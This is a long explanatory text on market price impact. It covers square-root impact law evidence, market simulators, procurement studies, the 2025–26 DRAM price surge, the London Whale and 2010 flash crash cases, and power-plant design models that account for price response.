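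The formula does not include time. Maitrier and colleagues write that, as long as the trader is not too large a part of the market, average impact depends neither on how long the metaorder takes nor on the number of pieces. This conflicts with the Almgren–Chriss model, where slower selling is cheaper. If time made no difference to impact, a trader who dislikes risk would sell as fast as the law's range allowed. However, in *Beyond the square root*, Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues (2014) concluded from about seven million US metaorders that impact depends logarithmically on both size and participation rate, the metaorder's share of all trading while it runs. On their account speed does matter, and a planner needs to model impact as a function of both variables.

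### Every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange

For a long time, the evidence for an exponent of 1/2 was incomplete. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, list fourteen earlier estimates, from 0.4 for options to 0.7 for Spanish shares. Many used the records of a single fund or broker, whose orders may not be typical. Two theories also predicted that the exponent should vary from stock to stock, and testing them required estimating it for hundreds of stocks with errors below about 0.1.

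Sato and Kanazawa had the complete record of orders on the Tokyo exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with an identifier for the computer account that sent each one. If one account cancelled an order that another had placed, they treated both as the same trader. They defined a metaorder as an unbroken run of one trader's market orders in the same direction within one day. For example, a trader who buys 10, 10, 1 and 5 shares and then sells 3, 2 and 1 has made two metaorders, a purchase of 26 shares and a sale of 6. They identified about 100 million metaorders.

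The study kept stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders and dropped days on which the exchange's limits on price moves took effect. Because an upgrade in 2015 reassigned the identifiers, the study treated each stock before and after the upgrade as separate cases, for a total of 2,299. For each case, it divided the size of every metaorder by the day's volume and its price change by the day's price range, then fitted the exponent to the averages, using only metaorders that took more than a minute.

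The exponent averaged 0.489 across stocks, with a standard deviation of 0.071. The same fitting procedure, applied to simulated prices that obeyed an exact square-root law and kept the real order timing but shuffled the order directions, again gave an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. The shortfall from 1/2 therefore comes from the estimator, as does most of the spread. If the two sources of spread are independent, the exponent could still truly differ between stocks, with a standard deviation of about 0.035.

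Sato and Kanazawa fitted 1,293 active traders separately, each with at least 10,000 metaorders in one stock, and found an average impact exponent of 0.493 with a standard deviation of 0.177. They count this as agreement with 1/2. But their simulation gave 0.521 for the trader-level fits, so correcting for the estimator's bias would lower the traders' average to about 0.47. For planning a trade, that is hardly distinguishable from a square root.

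The two theories they reject both start from large investors who split their orders.

- Gabaix, Gopikrishnan, Plerou and Stanley derived the exponent from market makers who want compensation for the risk of holding a large stock of shares. It should equal β − 1, where β measures how quickly metaorders become rarer as their size increases.
- Farmer, Gerig, Lillo and Waelbroeck extended Kyle's model to market makers who guess how much of a metaorder is still to come and set a fair price. The exponent should equal α − 1, where α is the same kind of measure for the number of child orders.

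Both α and β are typically about 1.5, so both theories predict the right exponent on average. They fail for individual stocks. A stock with a β of 1.8 should have an exponent of 0.8, but Sato and Kanazawa found that the Tokyo exponents stay near 1/2 and don't correlate with α or β. If either theory were right, a trading algorithm would need information on how the other investors in each stock split their orders.

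The coefficient averaged 0.84 across stocks (with volatility measured as the day's price range) and 1.5 across traders. Some of that gap may be noise from the smaller samples, but some traders may also move prices more than others do. Sato and Kanazawa propose studying the coefficient next, including which stocks have a large one. An optimizer can use the exponent measured in Tokyo but must still estimate the coefficient for its own market.

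### Scrambling who traded

Maitrier and colleagues used the same exchange data, for the 100 most liquid stocks from 2012 to 2018, to study the child orders within metaorders. They found that a single child order has a square-root impact once the market has had time to absorb it, and that this impact then fades as one over the square root of time. Together these two effects produce the square-root law for the whole metaorder. If N child orders of size q arrive at equal intervals, the last one contributes √q, the one before it √q/√2, the one before that √q/√3, and so on. The sum is about 2√q·√N, which is proportional to the square root of the total size, qN. With a small correction for the first few orders, this sum fits the measured curve well up to about 50 orders.

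They then shuffled the traders' identifiers at random among the market orders, kept the orders in their historical sequence, and grouped them into metaorders by the same rule as before. The resulting "metaorders" combined trades by unrelated traders. They were generally smaller than the real ones, but their impact followed the same curve.

Shuffling preserves how often each identifier appears, so some information about real traders might survive it. The same research programme addressed this by building synthetic metaorders from public data, which contain no identifiers. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* reports that their impact, including the decay after the last trade, was indistinguishable from that of real metaorders in proprietary records. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) tested the method on an artificial market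 with known metaorders and recovered the correct impact law, provided the rule for grouping trades was well chosen.

Maitrier and colleagues conclude that impact is essentially mechanical. In Kyle's model, market makers raise the price because a buy order may come from someone with private information. In the mechanical account, a buy order raises the price because the price has to rise far enough to reach final sellers. Suppose one share is for sale 1 yen above the current price, two at 2 yen, three at 3 yen and so on. Buying 10 shares raises the price by 4 yen and buying 105 raises it by 14, so about ten times the quantity moves the price three and a half times as far.

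The scrambling experiment is better evidence for a narrower claim than for this picture. Both the real and the synthetic curves are averages over orders that people chose to send, and news can make many people buy while also pushing up the price. A cleaner test would send orders at random. Maitrier and colleagues mention one from 2010 with results in line with theirs, but it is unpublished. They also say that their account of the search for a final seller needs checking against the data, and that they cannot yet reconcile the fast decay of each order's impact with the tendency of buying to follow buying. If the impact of each purchase faded that quickly, prices should reverse more than they do.

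In a large anonymous market, the average impact of an order can be predicted from its size and the market's volume, volatility and coefficient, without knowing who is trading or why. This result does carry over to the design optimizer. Some suppliers of shares raise their next offer sharply after a sale, while others, who provide most of the supply, barely raise theirs. But a buyer in an order book gets the best offer whoever posted it, so the response curve already includes these differences.

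### One American stock from public data

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) applied the approach to Apple shares on Nasdaq over 178 trading days from December 2024 to August 2025. Because the public feed doesn't identify traders, Vasaikar divided each day into 30-second intervals, marked each as mostly buying or mostly selling, and treated long enough runs on one side as metaorders. The first 20 days yielded 1,012 such runs.

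Vasaikar's main fit fixes the exponent at 1/2 and estimates only the coefficient, 0.69. When Vasaikar let the exponent vary, the estimate was 0.50, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.66. That interval excludes proportional impact and includes most of the earlier estimates. A square root fits only modestly better than a logarithm, and the comparison uses averages in four size groups.

Two of his checks fit well with the Tokyo experiment. When he scrambled the order of events, none of 80 attempts produced a usable fit, whereas in Tokyo scrambling only the identities changed nothing. So the sequence of buying and selling matters, apparently regardless of who is trading. In the other check, the price moved in the direction of the run in 86 percent of cases, against 51 percent after he shuffled the directions of the trades. Because he chose runs in which the market as a whole traded heavily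 in one direction, the 86 percent is not the chance that one buyer's order will push the price up.

This grouping also inflates the coefficient, because a run includes other people's trades. Vasaikar cites work that puts the overestimate at about a factor of two, so he reports 0.34 as a corrected value and treats 0.69 as an upper bound. A trader's forecast cost therefore doubles or halves depending on which value is used. The study has a single independent author and covers one stock, the most liquid in the country according to the paper, so it needs repeating on other stocks before it adds much to the Tokyo evidence.

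### What an average leaves out

Average impact is a poor predictor of how the price will move during any single order. The order for 1 percent of daily volume in a stock with 2 percent daily volatility has an average impact of 0.2 percent. If it takes one hour of a six-and-a-half-hour day, the price moves by about 0.8 percent in that time for other reasons. The price would therefore rise during the purchase only about 60 percent of the time, and the trader would need some 140 such orders to measure the impact at three standard errors. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) notes more generally that one trader's impact is very noisy and can be measured precisely only with large datasets. A firm that buys a metal twice a year will not learn the metal's response curve from its own purchases in any useful time.

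Other traders may also detect a large buyer despite anonymous trading. Traders in the Tokyo data wait longer between child orders as their metaorders grow, about 25 seconds for the smallest and 150 seconds for those at 1 percent of daily volume. Maitrier and colleagues attribute this to fear of detection. Impact levels off beyond about 50 child orders, and one explanation they offer is that other traders have noticed the buyer and come in to sell. Detection would then help the buyer, but it could as easily attract traders who buy ahead of it. The data cannot show what happens when everyone recognizes the buyer from the start, as is usual when a manufacturer negotiates with a smelter.

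The evidence also comes from busy markets. The Tokyo threshold of 100,000 metaorders is roughly a hundred a day in each stock. A market with a handful of contracts a year has no steady flow of orders to average over, and the theory of one buyer and one seller describes it better. The data also leave out days when trading hit the exchange's limits, when a large order could matter most.

A buyer who will buy again next month also needs to know how much of the impact lasts. *Market Impact* (2022), a review, reports wide agreement that impact grows more and more slowly while the metaorder runs and then partly fades, but the size of the permanent part is still disputed.

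### Simulators that generate order flow

Historical records contain only the orders that people sent. Estimating what would have happened if an algorithm had sold another 50,000 shares therefore requires either a formula such as the square-root law or a market simulation that reacts to the sale. Several groups now build such simulations with neural networks, trained much like language models to predict the next order in a stream. They test the simulations by inserting a metaorder and checking whether the generated traders respond as real ones do.

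Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested five market simulation models on five Nasdaq stocks. They inserted metaorders of 100 child orders, making up 10 percent of the market orders during execution, and averaged the impact of purchases and sales to cancel any drift. They then repeated each run with the inserted orders hidden from the model, so the orders still used up offers in the book but the model couldn't react to them. Comparing the two runs separates the reaction of the simulated traders from the mechanical effect of removing offers.

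All 25 combinations of model and stock showed an impact, at least three times as large as in the hidden runs. The models had learned to react without any training aimed at it, but their reactions did not match those of real markets. The exponents ran from 0.63 to 1.21, and on AMD shares the coefficient was 4 to 17 times the value of about 0.5 that the paper takes from real markets. The coefficients were larger still on EA, the one stock outside the training data. Impact also did not fade convincingly after the last order, whereas in real markets it falls to about two thirds of its peak within one or two execution lengths. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the models' short memory, which covers a few hundred to a few thousand messages, while a metaorder can span tens of thousands.

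They consider these models unsuitable for training trading agents, since an agent could learn schedules that would be costly in a real market. Ordinary quality checks would have missed the problem because they compare generated orders with historical ones. A plain replay of real data passes Nigmatulin and colleagues' check on undisturbed trading, even though it cannot react to new orders. Among the neural models, those that imitated the data better were, if anything, further from the square-root law. For now, a trader would forecast its own costs better with the square-root law and an estimate of Y.

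Other simulators come much closer to the square-root law. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, trained a model on 31.9 billion orders for 800 Chinese stocks and measured exponents of 0.532 for purchases and 0.524 for sales. Their simulations lasted 300 seconds, and the inserted orders targeted 0.1 to 1 percent of trading, a much easier test than 100 child orders at 10 percent. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.55 for a simulator whose inputs include the recent imbalance between buying and selling. Without that input, the price rose linearly as the order executed.

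## Large buyers and large trades on record

The Tokyo exchange data contain about 100 million metaorders. Researchers who study purchases of drugs or hospital supplies often have only a few thousand transactions, each with its own terms, so they compare buyers of different sizes. They find that a bigger buyer sometimes pays less, unlike in the alloy example, where the price curve rises.

### Studies of purchasing

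A large order can cost less per unit because the seller spreads its fixed costs over more units, or because a buyer that can take a large volume elsewhere bargains from a stronger position, as in the case of one buyer and one seller.

*Global strategies to reduce the price of antiretroviral medicines* (Waning, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compared prices in 7,253 purchases of HIV drugs between 2002 and 2007, mostly by poorer countries. It found no association between price and purchase volume for 19 of 24 drug forms. For the other five, high-volume purchases were 4 to 21 percent cheaper. Negotiation on behalf of many countries had a more consistent effect. Nine of 13 generic drugs cost 6 to 36 percent less under terms that a Clinton Foundation programme had agreed with manufacturers. Those terms also covered forecasts and payment, so the discount may not come from volume alone.

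How much a large buyer saves depends on how many firms are selling. *Pooled procurement of drugs in low and middle income countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2021) uses sales data on forty drug molecules in seven countries with different purchasing systems. It finds that central public purchasing led to much lower prices, but that the reduction was smaller when few firms supplied the drug. This would be expected if the discount comes from the buyer's ability to switch suppliers.

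Hospital mergers in the United States produced smaller savings. *Mergers and Marginal Costs* (Craig, Grennan and Swanson, 2021) tracked hospitals' purchases of medical supplies from 2009 to 2015. Acquired hospitals paid about 1.9 percent less after the merger, while the acquiring hospitals' savings were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hospitals had been paying noticeably different prices for the same items, so there was room for larger savings. An optimizer that assumed a volume discount would have overstated the gain from these mergers.

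A large buyer can also raise a price without using up any supply. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, used to base what it paid for a drug on the average price private buyers paid. If most of a drug's users were on Medicaid, its maker could raise the private price, lose a few private sales and collect more on all the Medicaid ones. Duggan and Scott Morton (2006), in *The Distortionary Effects of Government Procurement*, examined the 200 best-selling drugs in 1997 and in 2002. A Medicaid share 10 percentage points higher was associated with an average price 7 to 10 percent higher. Drugs that Medicaid patients use may differ from others in ways the study could not fully control for, but the mechanism is clear enough. Medicaid treated the private price as independent of its own rule, although sellers set that price with the rule in mind, just as the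 smelters in the earlier example could publish one price and charge another.

A buyer with a small share of the market can still face a steep supply curve. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much more work an employer gets by paying more on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where thousands of employers post small online tasks. It uses a large collection of posted tasks and data from five experiments that set the pay at random. Both sources gave an elasticity of about 0.1, so 10 percent more pay attracts about 1 percent more work. By the monopsony rule, an extra unit of work then costs about eleven times the going rate. The formula based on market share would have predicted an almost flat curve for employers this small, because it assumes that sellers move at once to whoever pays most, which workers on the site evidently don't do.

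### Memory chips, 2025 to 2026

Unlike those buyers, buyers of computer memory ran into a limit on how much sellers could make. Contract prices for DRAM, the main working memory of computers and phones, nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. In early September 2025, the *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, was forecasting that prices would peak late that year and decline from early 2026 as new capacity opened.

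The largest single announcement in between came from OpenAI, which signed preliminary agreements on 1 October 2025 for Samsung and SK Hynix to supply Stargate, its data-centre project. OpenAI (2025) stated that the two firms planned to expand production under these agreements, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. SK Group (2025), the parent of SK Hynix, called its agreement a letter of intent and described demand of "up to" 900,000 wafers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that sit beside AI processors. That is more than twice the industry's HBM capacity at the time. The agreement left the volumes to later talks. Neither statement gives a price, and in both, the manufacturers would expand supply to meet the demand.

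The share of world DRAM output that OpenAI's 900,000 wafers a month would represent depends on the output estimate and the year. TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, expected output of 2.25 million wafers a month in 2025, according to DIGITIMES, which would make the share 40 percent. New Kerala gives output as about 1.5 million, which would make it 60 percent. The right comparison is with output in 2029, because a South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI was seeking the wafers in that year, as Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025) reported. Nobody knows what output will be in 2029, but if it grew by 10 percent a year from 2.25 million, the share would be about 27 percent.

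Any of these shares would make OpenAI a price maker. It would also be buying from sellers with market power, since Samsung and SK Hynix together hold about 70 percent of the DRAM market.

Prices were already rising before the letters. TrendForce forecast third-quarter 2025 increases of 10 to 15 percent for conventional DRAM and 40 to 45 percent for consumer DDR4, an older type, according to I-Connect007's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends*. On 24 September, TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) forecast a fourth-quarter increase of 8 to 13 percent. Five weeks later, after the letters were signed, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised that to 18 to 23 percent, citing the cloud companies' data-centre expansion. By late November the forecast was 45 to 50 percent, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM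 prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025).

The price rose 93 to 98 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to GMT8 Press's report on TrendForce's survey. TrendForce forecast further increases of 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter and 13 to 18 percent in the third. Compounded, these increases put the price in the third quarter of 2026 at five to six times its level a year earlier. If the actual increases in the second and third quarters were about 80 and 40 percent, as the press reported, it would be seven times.

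The jump in the forecasts may be OpenAI's price impact, but that is uncertain. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, claims that the announcement pushed memory prices up further. Korean industry sources, cited in TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*, warned at the time that HBM orders on this scale could make Samsung and SK Hynix shift production away from ordinary memory. Buyers who expected that would have had reason to order early, which is a plausible way for the announcement to have raised prices even though OpenAI needed none of the wafers that winter.

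But too much else happened in the same weeks. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis* (2025), based on interviews with almost 40 people, describes many buyers rushing to secure memory. In October, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked Micron, the third large manufacturer, for open-ended orders, saying they would take whatever it could deliver at any price. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Korea to lobby for supplies. Manufacturers had been cutting output of older memory since 2024, just as demand for it recovered. Their stocks fell from 13–17 weeks of supply in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks by October, and they could not quickly add capacity because a new factory takes at least two years to build.

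The documents show that OpenAI announced a very large demand and that prices then rose much faster than forecasters had expected, but they can't show how much of the rise would have happened without OpenAI. Working that out would take something like a buyer-by-buyer record of orders and quotes, which only the manufacturers have.

For a design optimizer, how the other buyers reacted matters more than who was to blame. The elasticity formula for a large buyer assumes that rivals buy less when the price rises. In this market, many did the opposite. TrendForce found that the cloud companies' willingness to accept higher prices led other customers to follow to secure supplies. Reuters reported that distributors in Shenzhen issued quotes that lasted a day or sometimes an hour, and that a seller in Beijing had hoarded 20,000 units of DDR4, hoping prices would rise further.

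Take the earlier example of a buyer with a quarter of the market and a supply elasticity of 0.5:

| Rivals' response to a 1 percent price rise | Elasticity the buyer faces | Extra cost of one more unit, above its price |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 0.5 percent less | 3.5 | 29 percent |
| Buy the same | 2 | 50 percent |
| Buy 0.25 percent more | 1.25 | 80 percent |

The numbers are invented, but they show how an estimate from calm years fails in a shortage. The buyer's share and the factories are the same in all three rows.

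By late 2026, little of OpenAI's announced demand had turned into published orders. In March, Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI's first in-house AI processor* (2026) relayed a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM in the second half of the year. If each chip in the stacks holds 24 gigabits and a wafer yields an assumed 300 good chips, that is about 19,000 wafers a month, or 2 percent of the announced 900,000. In September, OpenAI still pointed to the letter of intent and had nothing new to announce, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Samsung in November, and TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that neither company announced a memory deal.

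Meanwhile, other buyers had signed or were negotiating large agreements. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly $1 trillion in deals* reported $750 billion in memory supply agreements that SK Group was pursuing with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic, and a $200 billion partnership between Samsung and Broadcom. Such totals include more than memory, and some of the agreements are only letters of intent.

Several US cloud companies also obtained multi-year contracts that limit how far suppliers can raise their prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). A price cap flattens a buyer's own response curve, so an extra order costs it less, and more of the increase falls on buyers without a cap. Nearly half of all purchases now come under such caps. After the negotiations ended, the North American cloud companies ordered more server memory. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動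 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, a Taiwanese report of TrendForce's figures, identifies those orders as the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. PC and smartphone makers are close to the most they can pay, and TrendForce expects prices to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter.

TrendForce forecasts that DRAM contract prices will level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*. In TrendForce's pessimistic case, prices start falling in late 2027. The firm's September 2025 forecast was badly wrong, so a designer should treat this one with some caution.

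A data-centre design chosen at mid-2025 memory prices was probably the wrong one. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total capital spending rises 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027. If so, memory spending would grow by more in dollars than total spending in 2027, and spending on everything else (buildings, processors, networks, power) would fall by about 9 percent.

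According to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, Nvidia is reportedly considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for a coming processor, the Rubin Ultra. Each processor would have a third less memory, but the same supply of memory chips would equip 50 percent more processors. Memory in the shorter stacks would cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabit in 2027. An optimizer given only the price per gigabit would reject the shorter stack unless the design could do with less memory. The change makes sense for a firm that can't get enough memory chips at any price and so wants to equip as many processors as it can from each wafer.

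In September 2025, market researchers had access to data on sellers' stocks and building times. Sellers had two to four weeks of stock left, so almost any surge in demand was going to raise the price, and a market simulation could have shown a large buyer this. Forecasting the surge itself would have required something close to a set of counterparty models, because it depended on the plans of perhaps ten companies.

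### JPMorgan's credit positions, 2012

Like buyers in the memory market, JPMorgan's traders needed to know what others would do, but they also needed to know what others knew about them. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts in which one side pays the other if companies default. Many of these contracts refer to an index, a fixed list of companies. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened.

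At the end of 2011, management wanted the portfolio to tie up less of the bank's capital. The traders estimated that selling about a third of the positions would cost roughly $500 million, so they instead added positions meant to offset the existing ones. The portfolio tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value.

Much of what JPMorgan added to its position was in one index, on which it sold protection against default. Its selling pushed the cost of protection on the index below the cost of buying protection on each company in it separately. Other traders could compare the two prices and conclude that the seller was very large. By early April 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg had reported that the seller was a JPMorgan trader in London, nicknamed the London Whale, and that hedge funds were betting against him. The funds needed to know little else, because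 a seller of this size could not leave quickly, and buying protection back would push up the price.

The bank's own prices had also become unreliable. According to the Senate report, the traders kept buying and selling to "defend" the value of positions they already held, so the market price partly reflected their own trading. From late January, they also valued the portfolio at the favourable end of the range of quoted prices, which concealed more than $400 million of losses by mid-March. On 23 March, when losses for the year were around $700 million, the head of the office told them to stop trading. By December, losses had reached at least $6.2 billion.

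One of the bank's risk measures projected in February 2012 that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, but a senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. The bank had also just adopted a new version of its everyday risk measure, which roughly halved the reported risk. Such measures start from how much a price normally moves in a day, so they give little indication of how far it will move when a holder of $157 billion has to get out.

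Nobody can separate the loss caused by hedge funds' bets from the loss caused by ordinary changes in credit markets or by the bank's own attempts to exit. The bank would probably have lost money even if no rival had heard of the trader. A response curve for the exit, based on the portfolio's size relative to normal trading in the index, would have made the tripling look dangerous in January. But a curve estimated from other traders' orders could not include how the price would respond once everybody knew who was trading and why that trader would have to reverse.

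This is also the clearest exception on record to the Tokyo finding that average impact does not depend on who is trading, because one participant had become so large that it could be identified from the price.

### The sell program of 6 May 2010

The third failure did not require rivals to identify the trader. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group, which news reports named as Waddell & Reed, wanted to reduce its exposure to falling share prices. It used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

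The rule makes sense if trading volume roughly tracks the number of willing buyers. It usually does, but it did not that day. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the number of buy orders waiting in the E-Mini had been shrinking for hours.

The program started at 2:32 p.m. Fast automated trading firms bought many of the first contracts, but they hold positions only briefly and soon began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

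The loop takes one equation. Suppose other people trade U contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each of the program's contracts k times before somebody keeps it. The program's sales, n, are 9 percent of a total that includes both the sales and the resales, so they settle where

n = 0.09·(U + (1 + k)·n)

With no resales, n is about 10 percent of U, and with five it is about 20 percent, so the program sells twice as fast even though no additional investor wants to buy. Above roughly ten resales, n never settles and sales grow every minute.

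From 2:41 to 2:45, the E-Mini fell by more than 5 percent. The exchange's safety mechanism then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices started to recover. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and it kept selling as prices rose, finishing around 2:51. The fall spread to shares through traders who buy in one market and sell in the other. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* puts the Dow Jones index at its low nearly 990 points, or 9.1 percent, below its opening level, and some shares traded for a penny.

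The 75,000 contracts were about 1.3 percent of that day's volume. For a daily volatility of 2 percent, the square-root law gives an average impact of only about 0.2 percent for an order that size. But the law describes orders sent at sensible speeds when there are buyers, and it leaves out the market conditions that mattered here.

How much the program was to blame is still disputed. CME Group, which runs the exchange, pointed out that the program made up less than 9 percent of volume while it was running, and that its orders were a legitimate hedge. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house near London, with placing large sell orders in the E-Mini that he intended to cancel, on that day and others. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders would have made it look as if there were more sellers than there were. The program's rule was still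 flawed, because a large seller has to expect other sellers in a falling market, but this evidence makes it harder to say what the price would have done without the program.

The same fund group had sold as many contracts before, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and that sale took more than five hours. A limit on how far the price could fall before the program paused would have broken the loop. To apply that limit, the program would have needed the current price, which the exchange publishes continuously, but not the response curve.

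### What the cases leave open

Investigators wrote hundreds of pages about JPMorgan and the May program because of the damage they caused. A large position that a bank sells off quietly gets no such report, so the recorded cases are nearly all failures. They show that a kind of failure happens and what steps lead to it, but they can't be used to estimate the odds that the next large order will fail.

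According to the regulators' report on the May 2010 crash, only two other sell programs in the E-Mini had been as large in a single day during the preceding twelve months, and neither set off a crash. Three programs are far too few to estimate a rate, and they ran in different market conditions. Studies of drug and hospital supply purchases come closer to a rate because they include ordinary transactions along with bad ones, but most of their buyers were much smaller relative to supply than the cloud companies were in 2025. A firm could measure how often its own optimizer misjudges prices by recording, for every large order, the price the optimizer assumed and the price the firm paid.

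## Power plant design studies in which electricity prices respond

Grid operators set wholesale electricity prices by running an optimization program under published rules. A researcher can write a similar program, add a hypothetical plant, and compute a year of prices with and without it. This is close to rerunning the market under different conditions. Nobody can do that for memory to see what it would have cost in the autumn of 2025 without OpenAI's letters.

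### Designing against a year of past prices

In US wholesale markets, the price of electricity depends on the place and the hour. The operator publishes a locational marginal price, which is the cost of delivering one more megawatt-hour to a given point on the grid. The standard way to design a plant takes a year of these prices, one for each of 8,760 hours, and treats them as constants. For each candidate design, the optimizer decides how much to generate in every hour. It then picks the design with the largest value of

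Σ (price in hour t × output in hour t − running cost in hour t) − cost of building the plant

A plant's output must stay within limits such as its capacity or the energy left in a battery. If a battery's trades don't affect prices, doubling both its power and its storage exactly doubles its earnings, whatever its size.

The method usually also assumes that the grid accepts whatever the plant offers for sale and that the optimizer has every price of the year in advance. Either assumption can make a forecast too optimistic, even if the plant has no effect on prices.

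Most studies still treat the plant as a price taker. *A Framework for Energy Management Modelling in Hubs for Circularity* (2025) reviews 52 studies of energy management, 47 of which include some kind of market. Where the plants trade with outside markets, the studies largely assume fixed prices, and none of them models the plant's bids.

### How a market simulation sets prices

The alternative is a production cost model, a market simulation that copies the grid operator's own calculation. Generators submit offers, and the operator accepts the cheapest first until supply meets demand. The last accepted offer sets the price for everyone. Suppose a small grid has these plants:

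| Plant | Capacity | Offer per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 300 MW | $0 |
| Coal | 400 MW | $20 |
| Gas | 400 MW | $30 |
| Peaking plant | 200 MW | $100 |

In an ordinary hour with a demand of 1,000 MW, gas sets the price at $30/MWh. In a peak hour with a demand of 1,150 MW, the peaking plant sets it at $100/MWh. A developer then adds a 350 MW plant that offers its power at $18/MWh. The price falls to $20/MWh in the ordinary hour and $30/MWh in the peak hour. An optimizer that used the old prices would calculate revenue of $10,500 for the ordinary hour and $35,000 for the peak hour, but the plant earns only $7,000 and $10,500. A 40 MW plant would have left both prices unchanged.

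A full simulation adds the costs of starting plants, limits on how fast they can change output, the capacity of power lines, and errors in wind and demand forecasts. Once a day it decides which plants to switch on for the next day, and every hour it adjusts their output and computes prices. The studies by Jalving, Chen and their colleagues described below use Prescient, an open-source program of this kind, on a test network that loosely resembles the grid of the south-western United States. Researchers rely on test networks because grid operators often restrict access to data on real ones.

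### Jalving's 64,800 simulated years

Simulating a year takes hours of computing, so an optimizer that tries thousands of designs can't run the simulation for each one. In *Beyond Price Taker*, Jalving, Ghouse and colleagues (2024) ran the simulations beforehand. They designed a steam plant to replace one coal generator on the test network, using four steps.

1. They described the plant to the market by eight numbers: its capacity, minimum output, ramp rate, minimum time on, minimum time off, marginal cost, the cost of idling, and the cost of starting up. They chose a few values for each and simulated a year for every combination, which made 64,800 years and took more than 10,000 days of processor time.
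2. They trained neural networks on the results. Given the eight numbers, the networks predict the plant's annual revenue, its number of startups, and the hours it spends at each of eleven levels of output. These networks are surrogate models, fast approximations of the slow simulation.
3. They put the networks inside the design problem in place of the hourly prices.
4. They simulated one more year with the chosen plant, to compare the prediction with the result.

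With x standing for the eight numbers, the optimizer in step 3 maximizes

revenue(x) − building cost − startup cost × startups(x) − Σ hours at level z(x) × running cost at level z

This formula has no price term because the revenue network's output already reflects how the plant's size and offers change prices and how often the operator calls on the plant. The optimizer finishes in under a minute.

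On simulated years that the networks had not seen, they explained more than 99 percent of the variation in revenue, against 82 percent for a simpler algebraic formula. Jalving and colleagues report that price taking routinely overstates revenue by 8 percent or more, while the surrogate's error is typically 1 percent or less. However, for the plants that the optimizers chose, the errors look different:

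| | Cheap fuel, fixed prices | Cheap fuel, surrogate | Expensive fuel, fixed prices | Expensive fuel, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen capacity | 177.5 MW | 177.5 MW | 177.5 MW | 177.5 MW |
| Predicted revenue per year | $30.6 million | $29.3 million | $16.6 million | $14.3 million |
| Simulated revenue per year | $30.2 million | $30.1 million | $15.4 million | $12.3 million |
| Error in prediction | +1.3% | −2.9% | +7.9% | +16.2% |
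| Simulated net result over 20 years | −$212 million | −$214 million | −$370 million | −$371 million |

The surrogate did worse than fixed prices in both cases, possibly because an optimizer searches for the highest predicted profit, which leads it towards plants whose revenue the network overestimates. That would fit the expensive-fuel case but not the cheap-fuel one, where the network's prediction was too low. The typical error of 1 percent is for plants across the whole range of designs, but a designer needs to know the error at the plant the optimizer picks.

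Both methods also chose the smallest plant allowed. Prices on the test network are too low to pay for any new steam plant, so the smallest one loses the least. The plants chosen with fixed prices did slightly better, by about $2 million and $1 million over 20 years. The study therefore shows that treating prices as fixed causes forecast errors, but not that it leads to worse designs.

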